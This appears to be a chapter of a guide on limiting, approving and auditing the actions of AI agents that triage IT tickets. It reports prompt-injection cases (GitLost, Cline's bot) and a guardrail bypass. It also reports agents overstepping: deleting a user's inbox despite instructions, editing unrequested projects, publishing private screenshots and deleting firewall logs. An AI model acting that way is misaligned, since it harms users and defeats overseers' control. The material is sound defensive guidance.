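Requiring both sets of rights does not work for every request. The employee in the payroll ticket cannot assign herself a role, so an agent restricted to her rights would have to refuse. To complete her request, the agent needs an account that can assign roles, ideally only the Payroll Clerk role. The limits on her rights then no longer protect the payroll system, so the software has to confirm her manager's consent before it assigns the role.

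## Limiting what the agent may do

An account that can assign only the Payroll Clerk role is an example of least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the rights its task requires. The rule is hard to apply because an administrator has to work out what the task requires, and then often finds that the software offers only broader rights.

Telling the model what not to do is a much weaker control than restricting its permissions. An instruction only influences which tool calls the model makes, so a call that goes against the instruction still works unless permissions block it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who instructed an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

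### Six dimensions of scope

An agent's permission scope is everything its credentials allow it to do. Two agents that can both "update a ticket" may differ greatly in the damage they can do, so the list of operations that administrators often have in mind is an incomplete description. Six dimensions describe the scope more fully.

| Dimension | What it limits | A narrow setting for a triage agent | What can happen without it |
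|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Which kinds of call work | Set a category, but never delete a ticket | The agent can run any command its account allows |
| Record | Which tickets, accounts or files it can read or change | Change only the ticket that started the run | One malicious ticket can lead to changes in all the others |
| Field | Which parts of a record it can change | Category and team | The agent can rewrite what the requester said |
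| Destination | Where it can send or publish anything | Notes that only IT staff can see | Private data ends up in public |
| Volume | How many times it can act | One note per run and 300 a day | An error repeats until somebody notices |
| Time | How long its rights last | A credential that expires after an hour | A stolen credential works for months |

GitHub, a site where programmers store code, supports most of these limits for its tickets, which it calls issues. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, a reference page for its agent workflows, an administrator can restrict an agent to certain labels, or let it close only issues whose titles start with a given prefix. An administrator who lets an agent update issues must still enable changes to the status, title and body separately. By default, the agent adds new text to the end of the body, leaving the original text in place.

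Limits on how long access lasts are becoming easier to set. *GitHub Narrows App Permissions to Pull Teams Off Classic PATs* (Smith, 2026) reports that on 13 October GitHub introduced narrower permissions for connected apps and made it easier to move users to tokens that expire. Administrators can only grant permissions as narrow as the software offers, so changes like these matter even to a company that already follows the principle of least privilege.

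Where an agent may put data is probably the easiest limit to forget. Developers often ask a coding agent to change a program and attach screenshots of the result for their colleagues. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published by a security company in September 2026, identified more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had published openly on GitHub in this way. *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026) explains that GitHub's command-line tool could not attach a picture to a proposed code change, so the agents created new public repositories, put the pictures there and linked to them. Some of the images showed customer billing records or an internal payments console.

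The agents were doing what the developers had asked when the leak happened, and no attacker was involved. The developers' accounts could create public repositories, which the task did not require. A company that monitored only its own part of GitHub would usually have missed the leak, because in 93% of cases the repository was under an employee's personal username. Blocking the agents from creating public repositories would have kept them from attaching the screenshots, which is a minor loss.

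### A permission table for a triage agent

The table below applies the six dimensions to a hypothetical agent that triages tickets for a company's IT help desk. The agent reads each new ticket, chooses a category and a team, and looks for duplicates. "Impossible" means that the agent's account lacks permission for the action, so the call fails regardless of what the model has read.

| Operation | Permission | Limit and reason |
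|---|---|---|
| Read the new ticket | Allowed | The agent cannot triage a ticket without reading it |
| Search the IT team's past tickets | Allowed | Last 12 months only, which is enough to find duplicates |
| Read human resources or legal tickets | Impossible | IT triage does not need them |
| Set the category and team | Allowed | On the new ticket only, from a fixed list. A technician can easily correct a mistake |
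| Enter the number of people affected | Allowed up to 20, after approval above that | The requester may exaggerate, and the number affects the priority |
| Set the priority | Impossible | A fixed rule calculates it from the category and the number of people affected |
| Add an internal note | Allowed | One per run, visible only to IT staff |
| Link a possible duplicate | Allowed | A link leaves both tickets intact |
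| Send the requester a standard reply | Allowed | The agent picks the reply but cannot write in it |
| Send the requester a free-text reply | Allowed after approval | It might contain something from another person's ticket |
| Close or merge tickets | Allowed after approval | A wrong closure can hide a real fault |
| Page the on-call engineer | Allowed | Once an hour. Waiting for approval could prolong an outage |
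| Reset passwords or assign roles | Impossible | This work comes after triage and needs different checks |
| Edit the requester's text, or delete a ticket | Impossible | Staff need the original to find out what happened |
| Email outside addresses or open web pages | Impossible | Either could carry data out of the company |

Some of these choices are debatable. A small company might let the agent close obvious spam, and one with exhausted engineers might not let it page anyone. The reasons are included so that people can dispute them and, when a team later asks for an extra permission, check whether the old reason still applies.

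The row on the number of people affected is there to stop the agent from raising the priority indirectly. An agent that cannot set the priority can still raise it by entering 500 people in a field that a fixed rule uses to calculate it. It could also choose a category such as "major outage", if a rule marks everything in that category Urgent. Ticketing systems contain many such rules, and an agent that can change a field can trigger any rule that depends on it, so it helps to list those rules before giving the agent access to the field.

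The approval rows only work if the agent's account cannot complete the operation. If the account can close tickets and the software only instructs the model to wait for a technician, an injected instruction might make the model close a ticket without waiting. A separate program should have permission to close tickets and do so when an approval arrives.

### How GitHub separates the request from the action

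GitHub applies this idea to every write. Its Agentic Workflows run AI agents inside GitHub Actions, which starts jobs automatically when something happens in a repository. GitHub opened them for public preview on 11 June and listed issue triage among their uses (GitHub, 2026). They became generally available on 28 October (Rojas, 2026). A developer describes the task in ordinary English, and a compiler turns the description into a fixed sequence of jobs with set permissions.

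GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the design assumes an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will abuse the channels it legitimately has. Suppose a user reports a bug, and the agent decides that the report contains two faults and needs a second issue. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the stages involved.

1. **The software prepares the text.** It checks whether the event may start the workflow, then cleans the issue. For example, it disables mentions that would notify other users and removes links to sites that are not on an approved list. An instruction in plain English passes through unchanged.
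2. **The agent runs with read-only rights.** It works in a container, a closed-off part of the machine, and a firewall lets it reach only approved sites. Separate programs hold the keys to the language model and to GitHub.
3. **The agent writes a structured request.** To create the second issue, it calls a tool that records the operation, title and text in a file. Nothing on GitHub has changed yet.
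4. **A separate job inspects the request.** After the agent has finished, another model looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and operations outside the workflow's purpose. It has no write rights and sees the stored files, not the live repository. If it finds a threat, the workflow stops.
5. **Another job creates the issue.** This job has the right to write issues. It applies the limits and cleans the text before it calls GitHub.

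The agent never holds a credential that could create the issue, so even if an injection takes over the model completely, the request must still pass the later stages. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) also requires each writing job to have as few rights as possible, so the job that creates issues, for example, cannot change code. The request passes from the agent to the writing job through GitHub's file storage for jobs, which keeps a log, rather than through shared memory.

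The inspection in the fourth stage is a weaker safeguard than the separation of rights. By default it uses the same AI engine as the agent, with different instructions, so the two may well miss the same problems. Administrators can add conventional scanners, which look for known patterns such as the format of a password or key. Like the filters on the number and type of operations, these scanners apply fixed rules that text in a ticket cannot override.

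Because all writes happen after the agent has finished, an agent that carries out repairs cannot make a change, look at the result and try something else in the same run. This hardly matters for triage, where the agent reads a report and files it. But an agent that restores payroll access would have to stop after requesting the role, and a second run would have to check whether the employee can now log in.

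### Limits on number and type

A workflow can request only the types of write it lists. Each type also has a maximum. In June 2026, the default was one new issue, one comment and three added labels per run. GitHub set looser defaults for some other types, such as ten closed pull requests (proposed code changes) and an unlimited number of security alerts from code scanning. By default, a comment goes to the issue that started the run, so a malicious issue can't make the agent comment on every other issue in the project.

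A limit on the types of action an agent may take is less effective when the list of allowed actions is vague. If an administrator lets the agent remove labels but does not specify which ones, the agent can remove any label, including one that marks a security problem.

The maximum also applies to each run separately, so a stranger who opens 200 issues may start 200 runs, each of which can post one comment. GitHub's specification says that an agent may create the permitted number of issues repeatedly, and recommends monitoring and alerts. A help desk would also need an overall cap, such as the 300 notes a day in the first table. An attacker could still use up that allowance by noon, but the agent would then stop posting and people would handle the remaining tickets, which is better than 10,000 misleading notes.

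Even with every limit in place, the agent can do something harmful that looks normal. One remaining risk GitHub lists is content that seems legitimate but does not suit the situation. For example, an agent might label a serious security fault as a documentation question. The request has the right form, contains no secrets and uses one permitted label, so a job that checks permissions would not stop it. The specification also states that secrets in new formats may get past the scanners, and that anyone who can change the repository's source can rewrite the workflow.

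Customers can also bypass the protection without meaning to. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), it does not cover workflows with direct write permissions or custom jobs. If someone finds the split inconvenient and gives a job a broad token directly, they must again trust the model not to misuse it.

### GitLost

The split between request and action restricts what an agent can write but does much less to restrict what it can read. Levi's *GitLost* describes a July 2026 demonstration in which researchers at the security company Noma exploited an agent's read access to get it to publish part of a private repository.

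The workflow the researchers tested was configured to start when somebody assigned an issue and to read the issue's title and body. It could post a comment in reply and read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones. The researchers opened an issue in a public repository and made it look like a request from a sales executive. After an automatic rule assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README file, a project's introductory document, from a private repository and posted its contents as a public comment. The researchers didn't need an account with the organisation. GitHub had guardrails against this, but the researchers found a wording that got past them.

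SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the same run also published a README from a public repository, and that a third repository had no README. Little was exposed, and these were test repositories, but the agent's read access extended beyond READMEs.

Reading a private file was within the workflow's permissions, and so was posting one comment on the issue that started the run. The harm came from having both in the same run, as in the Jira demonstration. A simple test can find such combinations in advance. Let *A*(*r*) be the set of people allowed to read record *r*, and let *W* be the set of people who can see the agent's output. The output cannot reveal a record to the wrong person if

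*W* ⊆ *A*(*r*) for every record *r* that the agent can read during the run.

The agent may read only what everyone who can see its output is also allowed to read. An agent that posts public comments may therefore read only public records. Internal notes at the help desk pass this test because only the IT staff see them, and they can already read all the IT tickets. A free-text reply to a requester fails because the agent can read her colleagues' tickets and she may not, so the permission table requires approval for such replies. A standard reply avoids this problem because it has no room for anything the agent has read. The test has to cover every way information can leave the agent, including web requests and files.

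Noma sells protection for AI agents, but its account is specific and it published its test run. The label "vulnerability" is more debatable, because much of the danger lay in the configuration. According to GitHub's documentation, the agent can read the current repository and public ones by default. Reading other private repositories requires a personal access token that covers them, according to GitHub's FAQ, so somebody has to widen the access deliberately. But a developer who does so to help the agent find related code could easily overlook that the agent's replies are public.

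Noma recommends giving an agent minimal permissions and restricting what it can post publicly. GitHub has a filter for limiting permissions. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes how an administrator can use it to limit an agent to one repository or to public repositories only. The filter can only narrow the access a token gives.

It can also hide content written by people the project has not approved. This would have kept the malicious issue away from the agent, but it doesn't suit a public triage agent, which has to read what strangers write. Such an agent should lose its access to private repositories instead. If investigating a fault requires private information, a second agent can investigate and write its findings where only staff can read them.

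### Cline's issue-triage bot

GitLost was a demonstration, but Cline, which makes a free coding agent, had a real security breach in February 2026 after running a triage bot with far more rights than triage needs. The company added the bot to its GitHub repository in December 2025 to read new issues and reply to them using Claude. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the bot by opening an issue. The bot could run commands and edit files on the machine that hosted the job, and it could fetch web pages.

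Letting an agent run commands defeats most attempts to limit its operations, because that one tool covers thousands of different actions. The bot had no permission to release Cline's software. But the release jobs ran in the same repository, and the security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could use an injected instruction to reach those jobs' credentials indirectly through the bot.

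Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January and published it on 9 February, after getting no adequate response. Cline removed the bot within about half an hour. It also tried to revoke the exposed credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry where developers get its command-line tool, so the exposed token kept working.

On 17 February, somebody used a valid npm token to publish an unauthorised version of the tool that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on users' computers. It stayed available for about eight hours before Cline replaced it. Cline then revoked the right token and switched to publishing with short-lived credentials that GitHub issues for each release, so it no longer keeps a permanent token that someone could steal.

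Nobody has publicly confirmed how the intruder obtained the token. The published flaw and the failed revocation make the triage bot a plausible route, but they do not prove that a prompt injection led to the release. If the token had expired after an hour, it would have been useless eight days later, even with the wrong token deleted. A company that revokes a credential should then try to use it to confirm that it no longer works.

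### Who should write the limits

The seller of a tool knows what each operation does but not which of a customer's records are sensitive. The customer's administrators know that, but they cannot foresee every request. The person who starts the agent knows what they want from it today but may not know what the tools can access.

It makes sense for administrators to set the agent's limits and for users to narrow them for a particular task. Whoever writes a ticket should not be able to widen them. When two rules conflict, the stricter one should apply, as it does in Yan's experimental permission software.

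A language model could also help write the limits. Yan built a program that reads each tool's description and sorts the tools by consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, so that one rule can cover many tools. On 100 tools it had not seen before, the program matched human judges on the main type of action 90% of the time. But when Yan simulated a rule that forbade a whole category, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category. When it again classified ten tools that Yan had chosen for their difficulty, it gave five of them different action labels.

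Yan concludes that the program is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own. A help desk with 15 operations doesn't need the program, because an administrator can review them in an afternoon. A company that connects hundreds of tools might use it for a first draft, as long as somebody checks the tools it labels harmless.

### An experiment on rules that users write

Yan tested whether users themselves write good limits. The main sample was 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the user's stated goals. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the request. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and to read the user's private messages.

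Yan compared three ways of giving permission. Users in the first group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model had decided beforehand that eight actions could run automatically and that ten, including all seven cases of overreach, needed the user's approval. Users in the third group first set four standing rules to "allow", "ask" or "never", one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

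| | Approve every action | Model decides what to ask | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the software asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests for approval per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the necessary actions through. Writing rules cut the number of requests by about 40% compared with approving each action, but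 the saving in total time was too small to be reliable.

The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision to the user. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 cases of overreach in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. "Ask" rules sent the other 199 to participants, who approved 133. So about 90% of the overreach that went ahead did so because a participant had just approved it.

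The drawback of "ask" is clearest for private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking anything useful. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", and 36 of the 70 attempts to read private data went ahead, through either approval or automatic permission. Participants did not know which actions were coming, though, so keeping the choice open may have seemed reasonable.

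It is unclear why this group approved requests so often. Selection could be part of the reason, since the people who most disliked an action may have chosen "never" and so received no request. But even counting all 31 automatic blocks as refusals, the approval rate is still 58%, well above the other groups. Participants also approved 24 of the 56 requests they received for actions they had said beforehand the assistant should never take.

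The comparison has weaknesses. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random but later recruited more for the rules group alone. The original random sample had only 16 people in that group, though it showed a similar gap of 25 points compared with approving everything. No real money or messages were at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes. The groups also differed in several ways at once, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of writing one's own rules.

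The participants also weren't IT administrators, who know their systems and could write much narrower rules than "ask before spending money". But the result is a good reason not to fill a permission table with "allowed after approval". An administrator who can't decide about an operation may choose approval because it looks cautious, but this passes the decision to a technician at a busier moment. If triage never needs an operation, marking it "impossible" doesn't interfere with the agent's work.

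Yan suggests that software could turn repeated approvals into a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as always allowing messages to one recipient. But the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) often approved familiar requests because they were tired or facing a deadline. An administrator should therefore check that the repeated approvals were right before making the rule permanent.

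### Agents that stay within their permissions but exceed the task

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners who use AI agents, mostly for programming, between June and August 2026, and then surveyed 115 others. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed other projects too. Another found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited a project's README without being asked. In both cases, the agent's permissions allowed the changes.

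These are individual recollections, and the study cannot show how often such things happen. The researchers dropped a survey question about unexpected behaviour because the fixed answers seemed too restrictive. They also recruited volunteers, who may have stronger opinions about agents than most users.

Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 98.1% said they were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 81.3% were more willing when the access had clear bounds. Two thirds were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task. Confidence in read-only access makes sense for an agent that works on one person's computer and reports only to that person. But in GitLost, the agent leaked a private file without changing any files.

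A company can close part of the gap by setting permissions for each task. In the workspace example, the software could have given the agent write access only to the project the user named, then removed it when the task ended. GitHub's default for comments similarly limits the agent to the issue that started the run. This is easy when the task comes with a record, as every ticket does, but harder when the agent has to find out which records matter, for example when one fault has produced tickets in several queues.

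Narrow permissions cannot always keep an agent within the scope of a request. If a technician asks an agent to tidy up one ticket's category and it also adds a note, access rules cannot determine whether he wanted the note. Salerno and colleagues therefore want software to distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. One fairly easy way is to have the agent list its planned changes before it starts, and have ordinary software refuse any change not on the list. The agent should write the list from the technician's request before it reads any text from outsiders, or an injection could add changes to the list.

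Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. He could not tell whether the new route respected his refusals. Such routes often do, and an agent that finds a way to finish without a sensitive file is doing well. But a user who refuses access to a password file may be refusing only that file, or may not want the agent to do anything that requires the password.

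At a help desk, an agent may get around a restriction by going through a person. An agent that cannot assign payroll roles could open a ticket asking a technician to assign one. This is a proper handover if the technician checks the manager's consent, as he would for any employee. If he assumes the agent has already checked, the agent has in effect assigned the role, even though the permission table still lists the operation as impossible.

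## Audit records, responsibility and legal duties

Suppose the technician assigns the payroll role because he assumes the agent has checked that the manager consented. Two months later, somebody notices that the manager never did. The company will want to know what the agent wrote, what it had read and who should have checked. It needs an audit trail to find out, which is a protected record that lets people reconstruct an action, its cause and its authorisation.

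### A sample log entry

An audit trail should let readers answer six questions about every change an agent makes. The table gives the answers for an invented ticket handled by the triage agent from the permission table. That agent needs approval before it can enter that more than 20 people are affected. In the example, a warehouse worker reported that she could not log in, then commented that nobody in her team of 35 could.

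| Question | Sample entry | Which software supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Ticket 48213, 3 November 2026, 09:14:22. "People affected" went from 1 to 35. A fixed rule then raised the priority from Normal to Urgent | The ticketing system |
| Which agent and version? | Triage agent 2, using its own account; model release, instructions version 14, tool list version 6 | The program that runs the agent |
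| On whose authority? | The "new comment" rule started the run; the rights come from permission table version 9, which the head of the service desk signed | The rule engine and the system that issues credentials |
| After reading what? | The ticket and its comment as they stood at 09:13:58, and two past tickets | The program that executes tool calls |
| Who approved it? | Technician 117, at 09:14:15, under his own login. His screen showed both values and the comment | The approval program |
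| How can someone reverse it? | Set the field back to 1, and the rule recalculates the priority. Nobody can recall the page that woke the on-call engineer | A list of operations and their inverses |

It is safer to take each value in an audit record from the software that handled that step than to let the agent write it, because a mistake or a prompt injection that corrupts the agent's action might also corrupt its record. All the records of one run should share a number so that a reviewer can put them together.

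The version numbers let the company check whether a bad week followed a new model or an edit to the instructions. The software has to save the inputs and the tool call when the agent makes the call, because running the agent again will not reliably show what happened. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, points out that an agent can act differently on identical prompts.

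### What the ticket's history leaves out

A ticket's ordinary history usually lists which account changed which field, and when. That covers the first row of the table and part of the second. If the agent works under a user's name, as Rovo does in Jira, the history covers only the first row.

The history also leaves out failed calls and reading, and reading was half of the harm in GitLost. An agent that tries and fails 40 times to open legal tickets leaves no trace in them, even though such attempts are often the earliest sign that something is wrong.

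*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even detailed technical logs, with inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions, miss many important failures in how people and software divide the work, such as unclear roles or oversight that exists on paper but that nobody exercises. In the payroll mistake, for example, a log could record every call correctly and still not show that the technician thought the agent had checked the manager's consent. One remedy is to add a field to the handover, such as "manager's consent: not checked", and have the payroll system refuse the role until someone enters the number of the consent record.

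### The agent's stated reason

Many agents also give a reason for each action, such as "the requester reports that her whole team is affected". This is useful, but it doesn't prove what caused the action. A model generates its explanation like any other text, and can give a plausible reason for an action that was prompted by a different passage in its input. The models in the healthcare test, for example, often named a danger and then chose too mild an action.

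An engineer can test a suspected cause by rerunning the same version of the agent on the saved inputs in a test system, where its calls have no effect. She runs it 20 times with the comment and 20 times without. If the agent enters 35 in 19 of the runs with the comment and in none of the runs without it, the comment very probably caused the change. She can only do this if the log kept the inputs and the supplier still offers the old model.

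An agent's stated reasons are still worth keeping as leads for investigation. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, describes a trial with Google of an agent that helps people apply for social assistance. The agent often included personal details that the application didn't need. Its recorded reasoning suggested that it sometimes considered them relevant and sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything, so the testers could write more specific instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends software that flags differences between what an agent says it intends and what it does. This requires the log to store the agent's stated reasons separately from the record of its actions.

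### Protecting the log

In an example from the Australian guidance, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs security updates to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that software hold any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. If agents can't write to the logs, a separate program, such as the gateway that passes on their tool calls, has to write the entries.

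People can falsify logs too. A common protection is to give each entry a fingerprint, a short code that software computes from the entry's text and from the fingerprint before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *e*ᵢ is entry number *i*, *h*ᵢ is its fingerprint, and *H* is a function whose result changes if anyone alters a single character of its input. If an administrator edits entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the one that went into entry 501. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute every later fingerprint, so the company should send the latest one to an outside auditor every hour. The administrator could then falsify only the last hour's entries undetected.

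The chain cannot reveal an action that was never logged. To find one, the company has to compare the log with another system's records. If the payroll system recorded 212 role changes by the agent's account in October and the log has 209, three are missing from the log.

An intact and complete log can also mislead. In another of the agencies' examples, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses and gets the agent to approve payments. The log looks legitimate because a trusted agent did approve them. Investigators then have the best chance of finding the cause if they can check a record of what the agent read beforehand.

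Standards for recording and authorising agents' actions are still at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft from the US standards agency NIST. It sets no requirements, but seeks public comment on how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way, and how to tie each action to a human authorisation.

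### Retention and privacy

What the agent read is the hardest thing to record without harming privacy. Tickets contain medical details, complaints about colleagues and passwords pasted in by mistake, and a log that saves everything the agent reads becomes a second copy of them. If the log saves only fingerprints (hashes) of the texts, a reviewer can later confirm that a given text is the one the agent read, but cannot recover a deleted text.

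One compromise is to encrypt the texts in a separate store, with a different key for each ticket, and destroy the key when the retention period ends. The text then becomes unreadable, while the log and its chain of fingerprints stay intact. The store should hold each text only once. The agent loop resends earlier text at every step, so a simple log of ten calls would contain the original ticket ten times. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that large, repetitive logs make it harder to find anything important.

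How long to keep an entry depends on how long mistakes take to surface. Staff will probably notice a wrong category within days, but a wrong payroll role may stay hidden until the annual audit. A company could keep entries about roles for 18 months and the texts used for routine categorisation for only 60 days.

Logs also record how staff behave, such as how many seconds each technician takes to approve a request. This may help a company find out whether technicians review requests before approving them, but the company could also use the data to rank employees, a different purpose that needs its own justification.

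### An inventory of agents, and an owner for each

A log entry that names "triage agent 2" is of little use if nobody knows who runs that agent. The Australian guidance recommends keeping a registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't listed. IMDA advises companies to issue all agent identities from one central system and to record whether an agent is acting independently or for a particular user.

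A useful inventory lists each agent's purpose, account, tools, credentials, current version and log location, and how to stop it. A list showing which token each job used might have helped Cline revoke the right one.

IMDA would let a company tie an agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A help desk should go further and name a person as the agent's owner, along with a deputy. A supervising agent cannot be held responsible for a mistake, and people in a department may each assume that someone else is responsible for the agent. The owner also needs the right to stop the agent, since otherwise naming an owner only identifies whom to blame. If the owner leaves, the company should stop the agent until a successor agrees to take over.

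The owner can reasonably answer for the agent's permissions, instructions and reviews, but an approver can answer only for what he saw on his screen. Technician 117 saw the comment about 35 people and could have phoned the warehouse, but he could not have known about a faulty rule that turns every large number into an Urgent ticket.

Some products now name an accountable owner in an agent's credential. Gillin (2026), in *ServiceNow adds AI agent controls and employee automation tools*, describes AI Passport, a signed credential that lists an agent's identity, permitted actions, accessible systems and accountable owner. In ServiceNow's demonstration, a customer-service agent could make refunds below $25, so the software allowed one for $18 and rejected one for $40. Administrators can pause or deactivate an agent, and restoring it requires a recorded explanation. The signature protects the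 owner's name from alteration, but it doesn't show that the owner still works at the company or has checked the agent since the credential was signed.

### How many completed actions to review

An owner should have someone review a sample of completed changes even when nobody has complained. The sample size depends on the error rate she wants to rule out.

Let *r* be the share of the agent's changes that are wrong. A change picked at random is right with probability 1 − *r*, so *n* of them are all right with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. She wants a sample so large that, if the error rate were *r* or higher, it would come out clean at most 5% of the time:

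(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *r*).

For an error rate of 1%, the formula gives 298.1, so she needs 299 changes without an error. For 0.1%, she needs 2,995. The formula is approximately 3/*r*, where *r* is the error rate. The earlier figure of about 260 flawless payroll changes came from the same formula, with *r* at 1.16%. At two minutes per change, 299 reviews take about ten hours and 2,995 take about a hundred.

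The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The sample is random.** The reviewer must draw it from all the changes in the period. Thirty tickets with ten changes each are not a substitute, because errors within one ticket tend to occur together.
- **It contains only changes.** If the sample includes look-ups, which rarely do damage, it may show very little about the actions that matter.
- **The reviewer recognises every error.** One who catches only 75% of them can conclude from 299 clean reviews that the error rate is below 1.33%, not 1%.
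- **The agent and its work stay the same.** A new model or a new kind of ticket starts the count again.

The formula also applies only if the reviewer finds no errors. An agent that is wrong 0.5% of the time, half the limit, would pass a 299-change review only about 22% of the time, so a single error doesn't prove that the rate is above 1%. An owner who wants to tolerate one error can plan a sample of 473 in advance, but can't start with 299 and extend the sample after finding a mistake, because the second chance would raise the risk of passing a bad agent above 5%.

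Random samples often miss rare, severe errors. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 changes in a month and five of them give someone the wrong payroll role. A random sample of 299 changes would miss all five about 86% of the time. If the agent assigned only 40 payroll roles that month, a reviewer can check them all in less than an hour and a half. Changes made just after a refused call, or after the agent read an outsider's claim that a manager had already agreed, are also worth checking. The reviewer has to count these cases separately from the random sample because she did not choose them at random.

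IMDA's framework describes how Dayos, an automation company, replaced its own ServiceNow system with an agent that handles every internal IT request. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets and access requests, need no engineer. A designated reviewer audits a cross-section of these tickets every two weeks, using a record of the agent's classification logic and confidence. IMDA gives no sample size, which matters because even a sample of 30 tickets with no errors would show only that the error rate was below about 10%. As with Eluna, a reviewer who reads the agent's reasoning first may be too quick to agree.

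### When ticket software is high-risk under EU law

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires logs and human oversight for systems it classifies as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I), or because its purpose is listed in Annex III. An agent that sorts IT faults and resets passwords normally meets neither condition.

The National Law Review notes that employment is on the EU AI Act's Annex III list of high-risk uses. The entry covers AI intended to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics, and AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. Ticketing systems allocate tasks, so whether that allocation counts as high-risk depends on what they base it on.

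| What the AI does | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Sends payroll faults to the payroll team | Not high-risk, because the choice depends on the ticket |
| Picks the technician with the fewest open tickets | Probably not high-risk, although a short queue may reflect how fast she works |
| Picks a technician with a required certificate | Uncertain, because a qualification might count as a personal characteristic |
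| Gives hard tickets to whoever solved similar ones fastest | Probably high-risk, because it allocates work by individual behaviour |
| Scores technicians' speed and tone for their manager | Probably high-risk, because it evaluates workers |

Annex III has an exemption for systems that don't materially influence a decision, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, so a supplier whose software ranks technicians by their past work is unlikely to qualify. Suppliers that use the exemption must still register the system in an EU database, but they now have to provide less information, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The European Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft when Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* described them this summer, so some of this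 may change.

Parliament and the member states amended the Act in July 2026. Under one new clause, AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as automation or service efficiency is not a "safety component", according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Ticketing companies could read too much into this clause. It may help the supplier of an agent that restarts servers, unless a failure would endanger health or safety. It does not help the supplier of an agent that allocates work based on workers' behaviour, because the employment entry applies whether or not the AI is a safety component.

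A customer can also make a system high-risk. If a help desk buys a general ticketing agent and configures it to assign work by technicians' past behaviour, the help desk may take on the legal duties of a provider, the Act's term for a system's developer or supplier. The amended text requires the original provider to give the help desk documentation, known limitations and technical access. That duty does not apply if the original provider clearly prohibited customers from making the system high-risk, so buyers should check the contract for such a prohibition.

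### The duties and their dates

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding faces in a crowd, and that list includes the people who verified a result. It does not say that a ticket system's log must name the approver. This weakens the claim in *Interaction-Trace Gap* that ordinary technical logs fall short of Article 12, although a company can hardly monitor its human oversight without a record of who approved each action.

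Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. It does not require a person to approve every ticket assignment.

A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work, such as the company with the help desk. *Article 26*, the Commission's summary from the AI Act Service Desk, lists the deployer's duties. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation, and report risks and incidents. It must also tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

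The deployer must keep the automatic logs for at least six months. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, this applies to logs under the deployer's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can set a different period. If the supplier hosts the logs, the customer should secure access to them by contract. Employers must also inform the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

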